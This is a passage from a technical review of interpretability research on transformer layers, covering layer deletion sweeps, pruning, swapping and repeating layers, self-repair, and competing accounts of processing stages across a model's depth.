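Layer deletion predates the language models discussed here. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. Most deletions had little effect on a residual network, where each layer adds to its input, as in a transformer. Removing any one layer reduced performance to chance in an older kind of network, where each layer passes on only its own output.

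They explained this by counting paths. If two layers f and g were linear, their combined output would be

x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x))

so information could take four routes: past both layers, through either one alone, or through both. Removing g leaves two of the four, x and f(x). Each further layer doubles the number of routes, and deleting any layer halves it. Real layers are not linear, so the expansion is only a way of thinking about them. But Veit and his co-authors also measured how training signals travelled, and in a network of 110 layers most of the gradient came from paths only 10 to 34 layers long. Lad and colleagues draw on the same idea when they suggest that residual connections let shallow subnetworks work in parallel.

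Path counting alone predicts that deleting any layer does equal damage, because every layer lies on half of the paths. It can explain why deleting a middle layer does little damage, but not why deleting the first layer does much more.

*Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) tested vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. The models tolerated the removal of almost any single layer, and swapping neighbouring layers did less damage than deleting one, which matches the later result for language models.

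Belrose and colleagues ran a deletion sweep on a transformer language model in 2023, a year before Lad and colleagues, and found that only the first layer was crucial. They noted that the first layer had also been exceptionally important in the residual networks of 2016, which processed pixels and so had no split words to put back together. Some of the first layer's importance may therefore come from its position, since every later layer learned to work on its output. This makes the damage from deleting layer 0 of a language model weaker evidence that the layer takes part in detokenization, though it still could.

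### What pruning adds

Engineers have a practical reason to look for layers that a model can lose, because a model with fewer layers is smaller and faster. In *ShortGPT* (2024), Men, Xu and colleagues scored each layer by how little it changed the direction of the stream:

block influence = 1 − average of cos(x, x_next)

Here x is the layer's input and x_next is its output. Removing the ten lowest-scoring of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by less than three points.

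In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of consecutive layers and then repaired the model with a small amount of further training. Scores on question-answering tests stayed close to the original model's until the team had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half in some models.

Comparing pruning results with a sweep requires some care. Removing a block of layers shows what a model can do without all of them at once, which is a stricter test than removing any one of them. But pruning methods choose layers that look dispensable, so their results provide little evidence about the layers they keep. Further training after pruning also lets the remaining layers take over lost functions.

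The damage depends heavily on which layers are removed. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) removed four layers, an eighth of the total, from a Mistral and a Qwen model. Removing the last four gave a perplexity of 62 for Mistral and 2,467 for Qwen. Removing four random layers from Mistral gave perplexities from 8.7 to 134.7 in three attempts. Gromov and colleagues' simplest method also removed deep layers but kept the final one. This probably explains part of the difference in results, and it is consistent with Lad and colleagues' finding that the last layer is fragile in Pythia.

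The same Mistral and Qwen experiments compared block influence with a score for finding layers that neither enlarge nor shrink an error passing through them. Block influence mostly selected deep layers, while the other score selected middle ones. Removing deep layers seemed to preserve task performance better, and removing middle layers preserved general language modelling better. A layer's importance therefore depends on the measure as well as the model.

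Even when pruning reaches the early layers, the effect of removing them is hard to interpret. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) describes greedy pruning of Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-4B. Removing later layers first did little harm, but performance collapsed abruptly when pruning reached the early-to-middle layers. The paper's explanation is that the shortened model no longer has enough depth to reach a decision. But the model had already lost many later layers by then, so the collapse could reflect the total number of missing layers as much as the role of the last one removed. Only a sweep that deletes each layer on its own from the intact model can separate the two.

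### Sweeps on newer and larger models

More recent sweeps give less clear evidence that a model generally tolerates losing a single layer when it has to write a long answer. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time from versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B trained to follow instructions, and tested them on maths word problems (GSM8K), programming tasks (HumanEval+) and summaries of news articles (XSUM). Removing certain single layers caused sharp drops in maths and programming performance, and the position of these layers varied between models and tasks.

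The task probably explains part of the difference from the earlier results. A model that writes its own solution has to continue from its mistakes, so one wrong number can make the rest of the solution wrong.

Early layers are not always fragile. In the same experiments, removing some early layers of the Qwen model had minimal effect. This does not contradict the result for layer 0, but it suggests that the fragile region can be narrow or interrupted. If several early layers built words jointly, removing any one of them would more likely damage the model, unless the others could compensate.

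Models with a different internal design show a broader gradient of damage across depth. Falcon-H1 combines attention with state-space components, which carry a running summary of the text from one position to the next. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports the effect of removing all the state-space components from one third of the model's depth at a time. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 0.568 to 0.255 when they were removed from the early third, 0.454 from the middle third and 0.538 from the late third. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, so the model scored barely above chance without the early components. Removing attention produced a similar gradient, except that removing it from the middle third reduced the GSM8K score to zero. Each test removed a third of the components of one type, so the results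 can't show whether the early damage came from layer 0 alone.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) includes the largest models in this line of work, with Llama 3.1 models of up to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 3 models of up to 32 billion. Skipping a layer in the second half of a model affected later computation and the predictions much less than skipping one in the first half.

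One of its tests is more informative about detokenization than an ordinary sweep. The researchers skipped a layer only at positions up to a chosen point in the text, then measured the change at later positions. Every layer ran as usual at those later positions, so any damage there had to come through attention to the altered positions. For a split word, this would mean skipping the layer up to "_po" and measuring the effect at "or". But the test covers everything that later text takes from earlier text, including facts and intermediate results in a calculation.

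## Testing whether middle layers are interchangeable

A model may still work well without a middle layer because neighbouring layers do the same work, or because the layer does little that the rest of the model depends on. Deleting layers one at a time can't distinguish these explanations, but disturbing many middle layers at once, or running one layer in another's place, helps.

### Skipping, shuffling and repeating the middle

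Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, disrupted blocks of layers, mainly in Llama-2-7B and in BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model that reads text in both directions. They widened a block centred on the middle of the model step by step, running the layers before and after it as usual. They kept the weights fixed, except that the standard tests for BERT include some further training, so BERT could adapt.

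They tested Llama-2-7B on HellaSwag, LAMBADA, ARC (science exam questions), GSM8K (maths word problems) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They rescaled each score so that 0 matches random guessing and 1 matches the intact model, plotted the median against the width of the block, and ranked the variants. The table lists the variants from least to most harmful.

| Variant | What happens in the block | Result in Llama-2-7B |
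|---|---|---|
| Looped parallel | All layers receive the same input, their outputs are averaged, and the average goes through them again, three passes in total | Smallest loss |
| Random order | Each layer runs once, in shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) | Gradual loss |
| Reverse order | Each layer runs once, last to first | Gradual loss, slightly worse than random |
| Parallel | As looped parallel, but with one pass | Gradual loss, except on GSM8K |
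| Skip | No layer runs | Gradual loss, worse than all of the above |
| Middle repeat | The centre layer runs in every slot | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

Every variant that ran all the layers did better than skipping them, so the layers still contribute something useful when they receive input unlike any in training. Shuffling did less harm than reversing, which suggests that order matters to some extent. Reversal puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, while a random shuffle keeps half of the pairs in the right order on average.

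If all middle layers computed the same function, repeating the centre layer in place of the others would change nothing, so the failure of this test shows that their functions differ. The failure may be so large because repeating a layer pushes the stream too far in one direction. If seven layers each add a vector of length 1, all in perpendicular directions, the stream moves by √7, or about 2.6, whereas adding the same vector seven times moves it by 7. Sun and colleagues observed this kind of drift. When they repeated the centre layer, the stream moved steadily away from the intact model's pattern of similarity across depth, and its variance became abnormal in the last two layers. When they skipped five layers, the pattern stayed much the same.

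The result for looped parallel layers also has a simpler explanation than the one Sun and colleagues offer. They suggest that some layers contribute only once they see what others have written, so a second and third pass let them join in. But their parallel variant averages the outputs. For a block of M layers, one pass gives

x + (1/M) × Σ f_i(x)

which shrinks each layer's contribution to 1/M of its size. Further passes make up for the shrinkage. The best number of passes rose roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block, as one would expect if the passes mainly restore the lost size. Adding the contributions instead of averaging them would help to separate the two explanations.

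Under most variants, including skipping layers, reversing them and running them in parallel, scores fell most on GSM8K and ARC and less on HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Sun and colleagues conclude that mathematical and reasoning tasks depend more on the order of layers than "semantic" tasks do. In one GSM8K problem about the cost of clothes, the model with parallel layers set up the right multiplications but got the results wrong, giving 50.50 for three times 16.50.

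Part of this contrast may come from scoring, since a multiple-choice score is less sensitive to damage than a written solution. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, because ARC is also multiple choice, but the rescaling may exaggerate ARC's decline. If a model scores 45% on one four-choice test and 75% on another, then drops five points on each, it loses a quarter of its margin over guessing on the first and only a tenth on the second.

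The general pattern held in other models. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, and the performance of Llama-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters declined at a similar rate when the same share of layers was skipped. Pythia-6.9B was more sensitive to these changes, especially to reordering layers.

### What the painter comparison claims

Sun and colleagues compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, with the residual stream as the canvas. Each painter has a speciality, such as birds or wheels, and either adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on unchanged. They all understand paintings in the same way, so a painter can work on a canvas from someone further back in the line. Sun and colleagues offer this analogy as a tool for thinking, not as a rigorous theory.

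The comparison makes two testable claims: the middle layers use a common format for the stream, and they do different work on it. The experiment that repeated the centre layer supports the second claim. To test the first, Sun and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the stream at different depths. The 40 layers of Llama-2-13B fell into four or five groups: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, a large middle group, and the last layer or two. High similarity alone is weak evidence of a common format, because the stream is a running sum and its values at two nearby depths share most of their terms. But in Llama-2-7B, the region of high similarity matches the region where layers can be skipped and swapped with little harm to performance, which is stronger evidence.

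The first layers do not use the format that the middle layers share, so they may convert embeddings into a form that the middle layers can use. Losing that conversion would damage the output for every token, whether or not it belongs to a split word.

### Running one layer in another's place

In a single-author preprint from May 2026, Garcia made this comparison for individual pairs of layers. In GPT-2 Medium, 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs had a replacement KL divergence below 0.10. The exception was layers 0 and 1, at 2.60. Non-neighbouring layers could often replace each other too. Of the 276 possible pairs, 98 were below 0.10, with a dense cluster in layers 3 to 12.

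Some of the figures conflict. The preprint reports a divergence above 2.0 for every pair that includes layer 23, the last layer. That can't be true of layers 22 and 23 if layers 0 and 1 are the only neighbouring pair above 0.10. For layers 4 and 5, it reports 0.036 in the worse direction and an average of 0.001 over both directions, but the average must be at least half the larger value, or 0.018. Small differences between pairs therefore deserve little weight. The divergence for layers 0 and 1 is still large enough to stand out, and it agrees with the sweeps.

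Garcia's perplexity figures for layers 4 and 5 are evidence against the idea that neighbouring layers do the same job, although the low divergences in the middle seem to suggest that they do.

| Change to GPT-2 Medium | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Delete layer 5 | 5.1% |
| Replace layer 5 with layer 4 | 6.6% |
| Delete layer 4 | 5.6% |
| Replace layer 4 with layer 5 | 5.5% |

Replacing layer 5 with a second run of layer 4 was slightly worse than deleting layer 5, though it should have been better if layer 4 could substitute for layer 5. Replacing layer 4 with layer 5 was almost the same as deleting layer 4. So the divergence after replacement is low at least partly because the model's output depends little on either layer. The two layers' weights aren't interchangeable either. When Garcia gave both layers the average of their weights, the divergence rose to 1.85.

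Deleting one middle layer also does less damage when the other layers are present. Deleting layers 5 and 15 together raised perplexity by 11.8%, and deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 raised it by 22.3%. The increases from deleting each layer separately add up to only 10.5% and 17.0%. Deleting the first layer does far more damage than deleting a middle one. Without layer 5, GPT-2 Medium's average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 48.0% to 46.4%. Without layer 0, it fell to 30.0%, and the LAMBADA score fell from 49% to zero. Garcia used only 200 examples per task, but sampling error can't explain a gap of that size.

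### Choosing layers by swaps or by replacements

Garcia then asked which score is the better guide for choosing which layers to remove. The next table gives the increase in perplexity after deleting three layers from two larger models. It also includes block influence, which ranks layers by how little they change the direction of the stream.

| Basis for the choice | Qwen3-8B: layers and cost | Llama-3.1-8B: layers and cost |
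|---|---|---|
| Swap scores | 15, 17, 20: 10.2% | 24, 25, 26: 40.3% |
| Replacement scores | 28, 31, 32: 48.1% | 9, 10, 11: 39.1% |
| Random | 10, 20, 25: 17.2% | 14, 19, 22: 40.4% |
| Block influence | 7, 11, 17: 20.3% | 2, 3, 5: 489.5% |

In Qwen3-8B, choosing layers by swap score worked much better than choosing them by replacement score. The 10.2% figure comes from a version of the method that picks layers only from a region where swaps do little harm. When Garcia spread the choices across the model, the damage was 15.3%, close to the 17.2% for random layers. Swap scores did better than replacement scores in both versions, but their advantage over random choice depends heavily on that restriction.

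Swap and replacement scores work equally well for choosing which layers to remove from Llama-3.1-8B. Both beat random choice when Garcia removed one layer (9.2% against 20.2%) or five (about 85% against 142%), but random choice did equally well when three were removed. The three-layer result is a reason not to infer functional similarity from successful pruning, since removing randomly chosen layers did no more harm.

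The block-influence result for Llama is more relevant to early layers. Layers 2, 3 and 5 change the direction of the residual stream relatively little, yet deleting all three raised perplexity almost sixfold. Deleting layer 2 alone raised it by 24.1%, compared with 9.2% for layer 11 or layer 25. So a layer that makes only a small change to the stream can still matter a great deal to later layers. But the damage doesn't always fall steadily with depth. In Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 1 raised perplexity by 23.0%, while deleting layer 6 raised it by 73.9%.

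Across the tested pairs in Qwen3-8B, replacement scores predicted the damage from a deletion better than swap scores did, with rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.62. The pruning results therefore don't show that swap scores are generally better predictors. Replacement scores can still lead to a poor choice of what to prune, because pruning uses only the pairs at the bottom of the ranking. In GPT-2 Medium, the correlation for replacement scores was −0.23. Garcia reads this as support for the method, but a negative correlation means that losing a pair with lower divergence tended to do slightly more damage.

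### Why a harmless swap doesn't mean equal function

As the formulas for the operations showed, a swap can be harmless for several reasons besides equal function. Replacing one layer with a copy of the other can distinguish equal function from those reasons, at least when the layers contribute enough for a missing function to have a visible effect. For layers 25 and 26 of Qwen3-8B, a swap gave a divergence of 0.056 and a replacement gave 0.334, so reversing the layers disrupted the model much less than using one of them twice. In Pythia 1.4B, Garcia tested 66 pairs of layers up to three places apart. Fourteen pairs had a divergence below 0.05 when swapped, but none did when one layer replaced the other. The two measures agreed closely in GPT-2, so tests on GPT-2 alone would not reveal the difference between them.

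The difference between replacing and swapping layers develops during training. Garcia measured it for neighbouring pairs at several points in the training of Pythia 1.4B. At the start, when the weights were random, replacement gave a divergence 0.03 higher than swapping on average. By the end, the average difference was 0.40 but the median was 0.07, so a few specialized pairs account for much of the average. The largest difference was next to the boundary of the stack, which is consistent with specialized layers at the ends and more flexible ones between them.

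Layers also tolerate reordering mostly over short distances. For neighbouring layers in Qwen3-8B, swapping caused on average less than half as much divergence as replacement. For layers three places apart, the two caused almost equal divergence. A layer can apparently run one place early or late without much harm, but moving it further does about as much harm as putting the wrong layer in its slot.

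### Whether a moved layer keeps its own output

Divergence measures only the final prediction, so it can't show whether a moved layer carries on with its own work or takes over its neighbour's. Lad and colleagues compared what the layers write. Suppose layer b normally runs after layer a, and a swap makes b run first, on the stream x that a would normally receive. Three cosine similarities are then useful:

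self-similarity = cos( b(x), b(x + a(x)) )

index similarity = cos( b(x), a(x) )

adjacent similarity = cos( a(x), b(x + a(x)) )

Self-similarity compares what layer b writes in its new position with what it writes in its normal position. Index similarity compares what b writes in its new position with what layer a normally writes there. Adjacent similarity is the baseline because it compares what the two layers write in the intact model. Lad and colleagues calculated all three separately for attention and MLPs in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL.

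Self-similarity was high for most components, but index similarity was even higher for MLPs between the first layers and the midpoint. When one of these MLPs was moved one place forward, its output was closer to its neighbour's usual output than to its own. The effect was stronger in Pythia than in GPT-2.

The two findings are compatible, because a vector can be close to two others that are less close to each other. For example, if the moved MLP's output is 30 degrees from its own normal output and 20 degrees from its neighbour's normal output, the cosine similarities are 0.87 and 0.94. The two normal outputs can then be up to 50 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.64.

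Lad and colleagues take this as evidence for iterative inference, the idea that successive layers make repeated small improvements to the same representation. In an extreme version, layers a and b could both write two features, p and q. Each would write p if it was missing from the stream, and q if p was already there. Normally a writes p and b writes q. After a swap, b writes p and a writes q, so the final stream is the same. Index similarity would be 1 even though a and b normally write different features.

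However, index similarity can be high without this kind of takeover. Both a(x) and b(x) are computed from the same stream, whereas b normally receives a stream that a has already changed. The two layers may write similar vectors simply because they receive identical input.

After the midpoint, the MLPs' self-similarity stayed high, but the other two measures fell towards zero. A late MLP produced similar output wherever it ran, and that output had little in common with its neighbour's. In GPT-2, attention kept high self-similarity and high index similarity in the second half, which suggests redundancy. In Pythia, attention outputs became nearly perpendicular to those of neighbouring layers.

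Garcia's results for Pythia 1.4B fit the pattern for MLPs fairly well. The five pairs that were easiest to replace all lay between layers 7 and 13 of 24, around or just before the midpoint. The easiest pair to swap was layers 19 and 20, in the region where late MLPs keep their own distinct output. The fit is incomplete because the position-sensitive attention in Pythia's second half should make swaps there more harmful. Still, the results suggest that, within the middle of a model, earlier layers can partly replace each other's output, while later layers do separate work that depends little on order.

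### Self-repair after a deletion

A layer can matter in the intact model even if deleting it does little harm, because later layers may make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall, where a model completes a statement with a fact from training. They found that when they removed one attention layer's contribution, another attention layer compensated.

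Because the final stream is a sum, the effect of deleting layer k splits into two parts:

change in x_final = −f_k(x_k) + Σ ( f_j(x′_j) − f_j(x_j) ), summed over all later layers j

Here x_j is the normal input to layer j and x′_j is its input after the deletion. The first term is the missing contribution, and the sum is the response of the later layers. Self-repair occurs when that response restores part of what is missing. If a layer normally adds 2.0 to the score of the right token, and later layers add 1.4 more than usual when it is deleted, the score falls by only 0.6. A deletion sweep measures only the effect of that 0.6 drop, so it doesn't show that the layer normally contributed 2.0.

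Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that repair also follows the removal of a single attention head, though it is imperfect and noisy. They identified two mechanisms. One is the normalization just before the output matrix, which divides the stream by a measure of its size. If a head contributes a vector of length 3 and everything else adds up to a perpendicular vector of length 4, the stream has length 5. Without the head, its length is 4. The remaining contributions then make up 4/4 of the normalized vector instead of 4/5, so their effect on the scores rises by a quarter even if no later component changes its output.

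The other mechanism involves what Rushing and Nanda call anti-erasure neurons, which normally cancel part of what a head writes. When the head is removed, they have less to cancel, which offsets part of the loss. If a head adds 2.0 to a token's score and the neurons subtract 0.8, removing the head lowers the score by only 1.2. McGrath and colleagues describe a similar effect in late MLP layers, which lower the score of the most likely token.

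Low damage from deleting a layer may reflect rescaling or reduced cancellation. Neither requires a spare copy of the missing computation, so low damage doesn't show that another layer can perform the same function. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout may still increase self-repair, which would be consistent with GPT-2's greater tolerance.

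McGrath and colleagues also found that removing one attention layer affected only a few later layers. Such loose coupling would make many swaps harmless, because a layer that doesn't respond to its neighbour's output can run before or after that neighbour. But they studied attention layers, and Rushing and Nanda studied single heads. Deleting a whole layer also removes its MLP, so the amount of repair may be quite different.

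Because of self-repair, a harmless deletion is only weak evidence that a layer plays no part in assembling split words. A middle layer could normally help build "poor" from "_po" and "or", with later layers supplying much of the missing information when it is deleted. Detokenization could therefore continue into the middle layers even though deleting one does little harm. When layer 0 is deleted, later layers may instead add to the damage, because they depend on its output.

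## Dividing the model's depth into stages

Damage curves from deleting and swapping layers have at most three regions: a fragile start, a tolerant middle and, in some models, a fragile end. Lad and colleagues use other measurements to split the tolerant middle in two, and so propose four stages.

| Stage | Proposed function | Claimed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins nearby tokens into words and names | Catastrophic damage from deletion and swapping; attention does much of the work |
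| Feature engineering | Builds features from context, such as the sense of a word | Probes grow more accurate and patching has more effect, with little progress towards the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns the features into plausible next tokens, with many components contributing | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear, and the prediction starts to narrow |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that only add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens appear, MLPs write larger vectors, and the prediction narrows further |

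The boundary between feature engineering and prediction ensembling lies around the midpoint. A damage curve can't reveal it because deleting a layer on either side does little harm. The curves don't show where detokenization happens either. Deleting layer 0 is catastrophic, which is the most striking sign of the first stage, but Lad and colleagues regard that layer as an extension of the embedding and think that the joining of tokens begins just after it. Busigin and Pinter used activation patching to place detokenization in the first 6–30% of layers across twelve models, which is usually more than the one layer that stands out in a deletion sweep.

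### Blocks of similar layers

To see whether the stream changes in steps, Lad and colleagues compared it at every pair of depths with centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each depth, one collects the vectors of many tokens, subtracts their mean and fills a table with the dot product of every pair. The table records which tokens the model represents alike at that depth. CKA is the cosine similarity between two such tables, K and L:

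CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij² )

Suppose each vector has only one entry, and four tokens have the values 1, 1, −1 and −1 at some depth. A depth with the values 3, 3, −3 and −3 scores 1 against it, because only the scale differs. A depth with the values 3, 1, −1 and −3 scores 0.8, because it keeps the two groups but separates the tokens within each. A depth with the values 1, −1, 1 and −1 groups the tokens differently and scores 0.

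In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B, the scores show blocks of neighbouring layers that are more similar to one another than to layers outside the block. Lad and colleagues found similar patterns in other models and take the blocks as a sign that adjacent layers do the same kind of work.

The blocks are better evidence for where the boundaries are than for what the layers within each block do, because CKA doesn't identify a layer's function. High scores within a block are also partly automatic, because the stream is a running sum. CKA also gives most weight to the longest vectors. If the sample includes a first position whose vector is a thousand times longer than the others, both tables mostly reflect that position, and a range of layers can look alike whatever happens to the rest of the text.

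### Word senses in the middle layers

For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear probes on the Word-in-Context task. Each item has two sentences that contain the same word, and the probe must decide from the model's vectors for that word whether it means the same thing in both. One of their examples is "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". In all the model families they tested, accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell.

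The effect is small, however. The plotted accuracies lie roughly between 52% and 63%, where guessing gives 50%. One reason may be that the vector at "bank" contains information only from earlier words, so it can't reflect a clue that comes later in the sentence. The probe therefore shows where word senses are easiest to read, but its accuracy is low even there. The other sign of this stage is the growing effect of patching. For this, Lad and colleagues rely on earlier studies that traced factual knowledge to MLPs in the middle layers.

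A larger set of probes supports the same peak. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on every layer of five models, using multiple-choice questions and a sentence classification task. They also reran 32 standard tests of how well a model's vectors work for purposes such as search and clustering. Performance on these tests peaked between 25% and 75% of the model's depth, where it was 10–20% higher than in the early and late layers.

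### Reading a prediction off each layer

Lad and colleagues used the logit lens to study the same layers, applying the output matrix to the stream after each layer and recording the entropy of the resulting prediction. A prediction that gives every token in GPT-2's vocabulary equal probability has an entropy of 15.6 bits. Entropy stayed high through the early layers and fell steadily from around the middle.

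They also measured the KL divergence between each intermediate prediction and the final one. Their plots show it high in the early and middle layers and falling from about the midpoint, and their account of the third stage also describes a steady decline from around the middle layers. In one passage of the June 2025 revision, however, they describe the divergence as low in the early and middle layers. The plots make more sense, because a prediction spread almost evenly across tokens can't be close to a confident final one.

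This and the probe results are the best evidence for separating the second stage from the third. In the first half of the model, the residual stream comes to contain information that a trained classifier can extract but the output matrix can't yet turn into a prediction.

Alternatively, the early layers may already hold a prediction in a different format. The tuned lens accounts for this by applying a small, trained linear correction to each layer's output before the output matrix. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested both lenses on multiple-choice questions. With the logit lens, the accuracy of sufficiently large models stayed flat until 40–60% of their depth and then rose sharply. The tuned lens gave much the same curves for two Pythia models and Llama 3 8B, so a simple difference in format doesn't explain the delay. Neither lens would detect a prediction that only a nonlinear method could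 extract.

### Neurons that promote or suppress tokens

For the last two stages, Lad and colleagues classified neurons by their weights alone, without running any text. When a neuron in an MLP fires, it adds a multiple of a fixed vector, w_out, to the stream. Multiplying that vector by the output matrix W_U gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every vocabulary entry:

s = W_U w_out

Most neurons affect many tokens a little. A *prediction neuron* strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, while a *suppression neuron* strongly lowers the scores of a few. Both types can be identified from two statistics of the list s. Kurtosis, the average fourth power of the standardized values, is high when a few values are extreme. Skew, the average third power, shows whether those extreme values are high or low.

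With a vocabulary of ten tokens, a neuron that adds 10 to one token's score and nothing to the other nine has a kurtosis of 8.1 and a skew of 2.7. If it subtracts 10 instead, the kurtosis is the same and the skew is −2.7. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0.

Across 16 models, prediction neurons first appeared around the midpoint and became more common in later layers, until suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. In the 11 models of the paper's first version, prediction neurons peaked at about 85% of the depth. Divergence from the final prediction fell as prediction neurons became more common, which suggests that they help to reduce it, although nobody tested this by removing them.

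In GPT-2, prediction and suppression neurons each make up at most about 3% of a layer. In the Phi models, prediction neurons reach nearly 15% and suppression neurons 25%. The method considers only a neuron's direct effect on the model's output. A neuron in layer 5 may matter mainly because a later layer uses its result, which its output weights wouldn't show. Neurons in the first half of the model may therefore contribute to the prediction even though the method finds no prediction neurons there.

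Lad and colleagues call the third stage an ensemble because they think many prediction and suppression neurons jointly contribute to the model's prediction of the next token. To test this, they gave the model 24 tokens of context and used the activity of these neurons at the last position to train linear probes to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". They selected 32 neurons and trained a probe on each one separately and on groups of the best ones.

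Every group did better than any single neuron. Among single neurons, suppression neurons gave the best probes, with accuracy close to the model's own. Groups of prediction neurons exceeded the model's average accuracy. But a probe with more inputs can ignore the useless ones, so we would expect a group to do at least about as well as its best member whether or not the model combines their signals. The probe also has an advantage over the model because it is specially trained to answer a single yes-or-no question. The experiment shows that information about "-ing" is spread over several neurons. Showing that the model adds up their signals would require switching off increasingly large groups of neurons and finding that the probability of "-ing" tokens falls.

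### Running late layers twice

Lad and colleagues tested the later stages by repeating blocks of three or five layers at different depths. Repeating layers in the later half of the model lowered the entropy of the final output. This fits the proposed roles of the last two stages, because if those layers narrow the prediction, running them again should narrow it further.

Entropy can fall without additional computation, though. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and an entropy of 0.83. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and the entropy to 0.44. The ranking is the same, and the new scores contain no more information about the text. Repeating a late layer might have a similar effect by adding its usual contribution twice. This could make the prediction overconfident without improving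 it.

In ordinary runs, the last layers don't always sharpen the prediction either. Logit-lens entropy sometimes rises at the end of Pythia models, which Lad and colleagues interpret as suppression neurons reducing excessive confidence. That is plausible, but it makes the fourth stage harder to test, because entropy can't show whether a model has reached the stage if the final layers may either narrow or widen the prediction. The remaining evidence is the high share of suppression neurons and the size of the MLPs' contributions, which grew towards the final layers in all 16 models.

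### Mixing, compression and refinement

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues draw different boundaries in an account they call Mix-Compress-Refine. In it, roughly the first 20% of layers spread information between tokens, the layers from 20% to 85% compress the representations and mostly stop mixing, and the last 15% refine the vector at each position for the next prediction. They tested models with between 410 million and 120 billion parameters, a much wider range than Lad and colleagues covered.

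Massive activations determine the boundaries between stages. At a certain depth, the vector at the first position becomes far larger than the others. Many attention heads then put most of their weight on that position, where there is little to copy, so they add almost nothing to the residual stream. Near the end of the model, the other vectors grow, the imbalance shrinks, and sharper attention patterns appear. The first transition doesn't depend on the text. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, it always comes at layer 5. In some other models, the mixing phase lasts only one layer.

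"Compression" has a narrow meaning here. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues arrange the vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix, with singular values σ_1, σ_2 and so on, and compute

H = −Σ p_j log p_j, with p_j = σ_j² / Σ σ_k²

The entropy H is low when most of the vectors' total squared length lies along a single direction. One very long vector is enough to cause this. Suppose a text has 100 tokens, the first vector has length 1,000, and the other 99 have length 1 and are all perpendicular to one another. More than 99.9% of the total squared length lies along the first vector, so H is close to zero even though the other 99 vectors all point in different directions. Low entropy therefore doesn't show that the model has discarded or merged information about the words.

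Another measure of dimension changes in the opposite direction. *Transformer Stages*, a teaching text by Kowshik and Loftus (2024), describes work in which Emily Cheng and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a model's representations actually occupy. The estimate peaked in the middle layers of all five models, and the peak disappeared when the text was random. Both results can be right, because this estimate depends on the distances between close neighbours, which one distant vector hardly affects.

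Not all language models have a compression phase. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies both accounts to models that run the same group of layers several times, and reports that these models do not consistently compress the stream.

The next table sets the two divisions beside a third, from work on how models use their depth.

| Part of the model | Four stages | Mix-Compress-Refine | Two halves |
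|---|---|---|---|
| First layers | Detokenization | Mixing (0–20%) | Layers gather information and build on one another |
| Up to the midpoint | Feature engineering | Compression (20–85%) | The same |
| From the midpoint to about 85% | Prediction ensembling | Compression, continued | Layers refine the current prediction largely independently |
| Last layers | Residual sharpening | Refinement (85–100%) | The same, but the last few layers change the stream more |

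The midpoint, the best-supported boundary in the four-stage account, falls in the middle of the compression phase. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also noticed a change there, with performance on prediction tasks improving mainly in the later part of that phase. They didn't start a new phase there because massive activations neither appear nor disappear at that depth. The number of stages therefore depends partly on which quantity researchers use to mark them.

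### Whether early attention is local or diffuse

The two accounts seem to disagree about the first layers, where detokenization would take place. Lad and colleagues report that attention in these layers strongly favours nearby tokens, as one would expect if heads were collecting the pieces of a word. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues instead report that attention is spread across the whole text.

Lad and colleagues measured the average attention weight on the preceding 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tokens, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured a mixing score, the average entropy of each position's attention weights. The score is 0 when each position gives all its weight to a single position. They found scores above 0.7 in early layers and about 0.3 to 0.4 after the massive activation appears. Their printed formula doesn't divide the entropy by its maximum, but the figures make sense only if they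 did so. Without the division, 0.7 is roughly the entropy of an even split between two positions, which is not very diffuse.

A head can score high on both measures. One head, attending from the hundredth position of a text, might give 2% of its attention to each of the 20 nearest positions, including its own, and 0.75% to each of the other 80. A second head at that position might give 90% to the first position in the text, and a third might give 90% to the previous token, with both spreading the rest evenly.

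| Head | Weight on the 16 preceding tokens | Mixing score |
|---|---|---|
| Broad, but favouring nearby tokens | 32% | 0.98 |
| Attention sink | 2% | 0.17 |
| Previous token | 92% | 0.17 |

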